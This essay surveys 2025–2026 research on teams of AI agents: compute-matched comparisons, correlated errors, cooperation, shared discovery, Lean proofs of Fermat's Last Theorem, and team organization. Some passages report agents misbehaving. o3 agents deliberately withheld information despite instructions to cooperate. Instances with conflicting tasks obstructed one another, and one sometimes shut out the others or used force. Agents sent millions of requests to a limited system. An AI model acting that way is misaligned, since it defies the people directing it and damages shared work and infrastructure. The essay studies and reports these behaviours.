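Researchers can test some of these predictions more cleanly on AI than on people, because every member of an AI team can be the same model with the same instructions. The results depend heavily on the comparison, since four agents may beat one only because they did four times as much work. A stricter test gives the team and the single agent the same amount of computing, which researchers often count in *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Passing that test is like raising output per worker. A team that fails can still get more done in total, so an owner with plenty of computers may want it anyway.

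### One budget, split several ways

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. In the simplest teams, members worked separately and pooled their answers. In others they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent.

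| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the worst and best kinds of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative, so the best teams (+80.8%) raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35% to 63%. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

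Financial analysis divides easily. One agent can read a company's official filings while another reads the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent went through these sources one at a time and covered them less thoroughly. The planning tasks came from Minecraft, a building game, and each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, for example, an agent looks up the recipe, lays out the stone and crafts the wall. Teams gave the recipe to one agent and the stock check to another, when a single agent could do both almost instantly, and used up their budget on messages. The worst teams did 70.0% worse than a single agent.

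Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, since they had less room to improve and still had the overhead of coordinating. A low single-agent success rate did not guarantee a gain, though, as the results for web research and command-line tasks show.

Kim and colleagues estimate that teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator who checked the work. These figures measure the extra work that errors caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination.

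Their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance among combinations left out of the fitting. A simpler version, which used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The full model picked the best arrangement 87% of the time, but the combinations it had to predict came from the same six kinds of task it was fitted on, so this is weak evidence that it would work on other kinds.

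According to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, Stanford researchers similarly found that most of the apparent advantage of teams comes from using more computing power, with some important exceptions.

A team may be worth having for its speed alone. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents programming jobs with 20 parts each. Nearly all the parts were independent in the first version, half of them formed a chain in the second, and most depended on other parts in the third. By Amdahl's law, five agents could finish these versions at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one. The measured speedups followed the same order, with almost none on the third version. On the first version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell clearly short of the limit, while Claude Sonnet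 4.6 did not.

### Copies that think alike

The formula for effective team size treats the correlation between members' errors as fixed. Bertalanič and Fortuna let it change with the size of the team, as cN^−b. (They write β for b, but it is unrelated to the scaling exponent.) The effective size as a share of the actual size is then

R(N) = 1/(1 + c(N − 1)N^−b)

If b is 0, the correlation is the same in every team, and the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If b is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team.

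Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted this law to teams of up to 30 agents that answered a question, read one another's answers, and then answered twice more. On difficult multiple-choice exam questions, b was about 0 and c was 0.85. R(30) is then 1/(1 + 0.85 × 29), or 0.039, so 30 debating agents produced about as much variety as 1.2 independent ones. The copies nearly always agreed before the debate started, so debate was not the main cause. On mathematical word problems, they disagreed more at first, and debate reduced variety. Thirty debating agents had an effective size of about 1.8, compared with about 6 when each agent reconsidered only its own answer.

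A team can stay accurate as its answers become less varied, because its agents may be agreeing on the right answer. On the word problems, more agents switched from wrong answers to right ones than from right to wrong. But reconsidering without debate produced nearly all of this benefit, and debate was never more than 3 percentage points better. Agents improved about as much when the answers they were shown as other agents' came from unrelated problems. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing models from different families raised the limit on accuracy.

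Most of these models were small, with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, and leading models might debate more usefully. But leading models also seem to think alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 copies of a Claude model started work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate working copy of the code, with the same name. If the other 12 all chose different names, 35% of pairs agreed. Treating that share as a correlation gives the 30 agents an effective size of about 2.7.

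Choosing the same name does little harm, but other shared habits can be more harmful. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and will not all be the same model. Agents can also become more alike by interacting. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on an experiment in which agents choosing between two meaningless options converged on one, with no reward for doing so.

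The evidence is mixed on whether thinking alike hurts AI teams in generating new ideas, where it should be a particular handicap. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that agents' ideas can become less varied when they generate them together. Hu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 from human teams on six problems. The AI teams' ideas were more creative by 1.5 standard deviations, a very large difference, and were also more creative than those of single agents. Both findings could be true, because each idea may be original by human standards even if the AI teams' ideas resemble one another.

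### Withheld help and clashing tasks

Agents that think alike do not always help one another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a game where an agent loses nothing by helping another. Ten copies of a model each start with some of 100 pieces of information, and each task needs four pieces. A public list shows who holds what. Any agent can ask for a piece, and the holder can send a copy and keep the original. The researchers told all the agents to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

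A simple program that always asks, always shares and submits finished work immediately completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, teams of Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%, and teams of OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50%. Teams of o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, completed 17%. Across the eight models tested, general ability hardly predicted the results.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached 15%. The agents' private reasoning suggests that much of the withholding was deliberate, although they gained nothing by it. But the test may overstate how much the agents withheld on purpose. o3-mini had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, and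 automatic requests should have made the game easier, yet its score fell from 50% to 17%. The number of requests may have overwhelmed it.

The remedies were simple. A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of models that understood the aim but played badly. An employer of such agents would therefore face something like an agency cost, even though the agents had no interests of their own. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

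Newer models have improved a lot at pooling facts. Anthropic ran hidden-profile tests, in which groups of four agents chose between two options and each agent alone knew some of the decisive facts. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so almost all of the errors came from working as a group.

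Groups can also waste their best member's ability. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams free to organize themselves tended to compromise between expert and inexpert opinions.

Conflicts can arise among identical copies just because they have different instructions. Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The instances quickly assumed that the others were hindering them on purpose, and they obstructed one another's work. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs either never ended or ended with one instance shutting out the others. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one instance had used force and then backed down. In many of the successful runs, the instances worked out that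 they had conflicting orders and asked a person to decide.

### Building on one another's discoveries

Teams do better when members can use what others find. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The team, using Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5, found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

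So the team found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents. But the separate agents had been told to search the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, both methods found about the same number per token. The team's advantage may therefore have come mostly from being free to choose where to search. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would have been better than using either alone. Members of the team also built their own tools and began to specialize in particular kinds of flaw, as Becker and Murphy's theory of specialization would predict.

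Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found a much larger benefit from communication itself. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Agents in a team posted their findings and failures to a shared log. They could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing that it worked clearly better, and even then had to keep some variation of their own.

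Three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 independent ones, and five solved as many as 33. In one game, 64 attempts by single agents all failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Averaged across the 25 games, a single agent succeeded less than 1% of the time and a team of five 8% of the time, which implies a scaling exponent above 1.29 over this range. The team of five wrote almost twice as many tokens as five independent agents, but independent agents would have needed about five times as many tokens as the team to match its success.

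Few experiments of any kind show such strongly increasing returns. But this result comes from only four of the 25 games, and from Sonnet 4.6, a model that is bad at these games. Some newer models solve them easily. The exponent also could not stay this high as teams grew, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

The benefit of communicating depended on having enough time and a clear measure of progress. When agents had written less than about 400,000 tokens each, independent agents were ahead of communicating ones, because communicating had used up effort without yet improving results. In the games, reaching the next level proved that an idea had worked. On a set of command-line tasks where it is hard to tell which of two unfinished solutions is better, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Kim and colleagues also found little benefit from teams on command-line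 tasks.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. They attribute the rise to the growing effort of coordination, in line with Brooks's law. But the comparison counted only tokens, and idle agents use very few, so eight is not necessarily the best team size.

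### Fermat's Last Theorem with dozens of agents and with a thousand

Mathematical proof suits large AI teams unusually well. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step, so agents don't need to trust each other's work. A long proof also breaks into thousands of smaller statements that different agents can work on.

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens to write 13 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did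 it* puts the cost at about $300,000 at Anthropic's price for a comparable model.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which statements depend on which. An agent could look up what still needed proving and work on it without knowing much about the rest, as Apollo's engineers could work on one part of a spacecraft.

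Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people set occasional priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false statements early. So copies of one model can usefully check each other, at least on questions that a careful argument can settle.

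In November, a team of 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, produced the proof again in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the team used a third as many output tokens as the earlier effort and wrote a proof a seventh as long. The agents had only general tools and a shared database in which they claimed tasks and left notes. They worked without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them.

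The second team was about nine times as fast, but the teams differed in more than size. The second used a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. It also started with 47 proved lemmas (intermediate results) from the first proof and a list of 60 statements to prove, which outlined the route to the result. This head start, and knowing that a proof existed, should have made it faster. The comparison also cannot show that Prove2Me had become unnecessary, since the list of statements served part of the same purpose.

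The thousand agents do not seem to have been fully occupied. If the first team had about 50 members, each wrote roughly 450,000 tokens an hour, compared with about 70,000 for each of the thousand. Many of the thousand may have spent much of the time waiting for Lean to check a file or for another agent to finish a lemma. Hardware was also a limit. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 on a single shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The thousand-agent team needed a separate virtual machine for each agent.

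### Better models or better organization?

In its game-building experiment, Anthropic varied the model, the organization and the size of the team separately. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. It made little difference whether a team was only told to work together, had set roles such as programmer or play tester, or had an agent with the title of CEO who assigned the work.

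The choice of model mattered much more. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that reached the shared version of the game fell steeply as teams grew. Their teams of 80 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most unresolved, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by having each agent work almost entirely on its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. All the games were bad. They were confusing to play and did not run at human speed, and better teamwork did not fix the agents' poor judgement of what makes a game enjoyable.

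When a team does better with a better model, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from teamwork, because single agents usually improve too. In the search for security flaws, a team of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 and a team of Mythos Preview agents found 266, but Mythos Preview may simply be better at finding flaws. The hidden-profile tests are more informative about teamwork, because single agents did well with every model and only the groups' results differed.

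The way agents are organized can still make a large difference when the model is the same. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a team that worked in phases solved 78%. The researchers had noticed that collaborating agents tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early, so the phased system explores alternatives first and then has a team check each promising answer.

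Those percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems. The gap between 8 and 18 is too large to attribute to luck, but the five-problem difference between the two kinds of team is less certain to be real. Lattimer and colleagues also tested ten agents on other tasks, both as one group and as several separate teams. The better structure varied by task and gained up to 13 percentage points.

The phased system helped and the CEO did not, probably because the phases changed what agents looked at and when they checked it. This counters the tendency of copies to agree too soon, which a job title does not affect. A mathematical answer is also easier to check than a game, so a good procedure can help more. The difference between changing the procedure and assigning a title also helps to explain the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where agents succeeded with a map of unfinished work after failing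 without one.

Other researchers are trying to let agents improve the organization themselves. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) describes teams in which one member reviews earlier work and rewrites the strategy for working together. In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban replace the central plan with a market. Their agents propose lemmas, attach rewards to them and compete to prove them, so prices partly replace a manager.

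### Speed and new ideas

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that very large teams of agents will be much cleverer than small ones. He argues that extra agents mainly add speed, because they can solve many problems at once, and that on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop. He also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. But experiments need computers as well as ideas, so a hardware shortage could produce the same figures.

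Park and colleagues' results are hard to fit into this view. Their teams solved a game that no single agent had solved in 64 tries. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents also spent 96 hours trying to shrink a program that recognizes handwritten digits while keeping it 99.4% accurate. They reduced it to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best known human solution and 3,160 for the best agent working independently. Working as a team therefore gave these agents more than speed. But the team had only four members, while Naam's argument concerns how much another million would add.

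The broadest test of a large research community gives Naam more support. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up. They reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, and nearly a third of the first laboratory's 62 agents issued public corrections to their own work before publishing it. They produced few new ideas, but most of their experiments used fairly small language models so that others could repeat them, which may have left less to discover.

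OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem shows that a group of about 10,000 agents can produce important new mathematics, but not how many of those agents were needed. To find that out, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to teams of different sizes, all using the same model, and let the smaller teams run longer so that every team had the same total compute.
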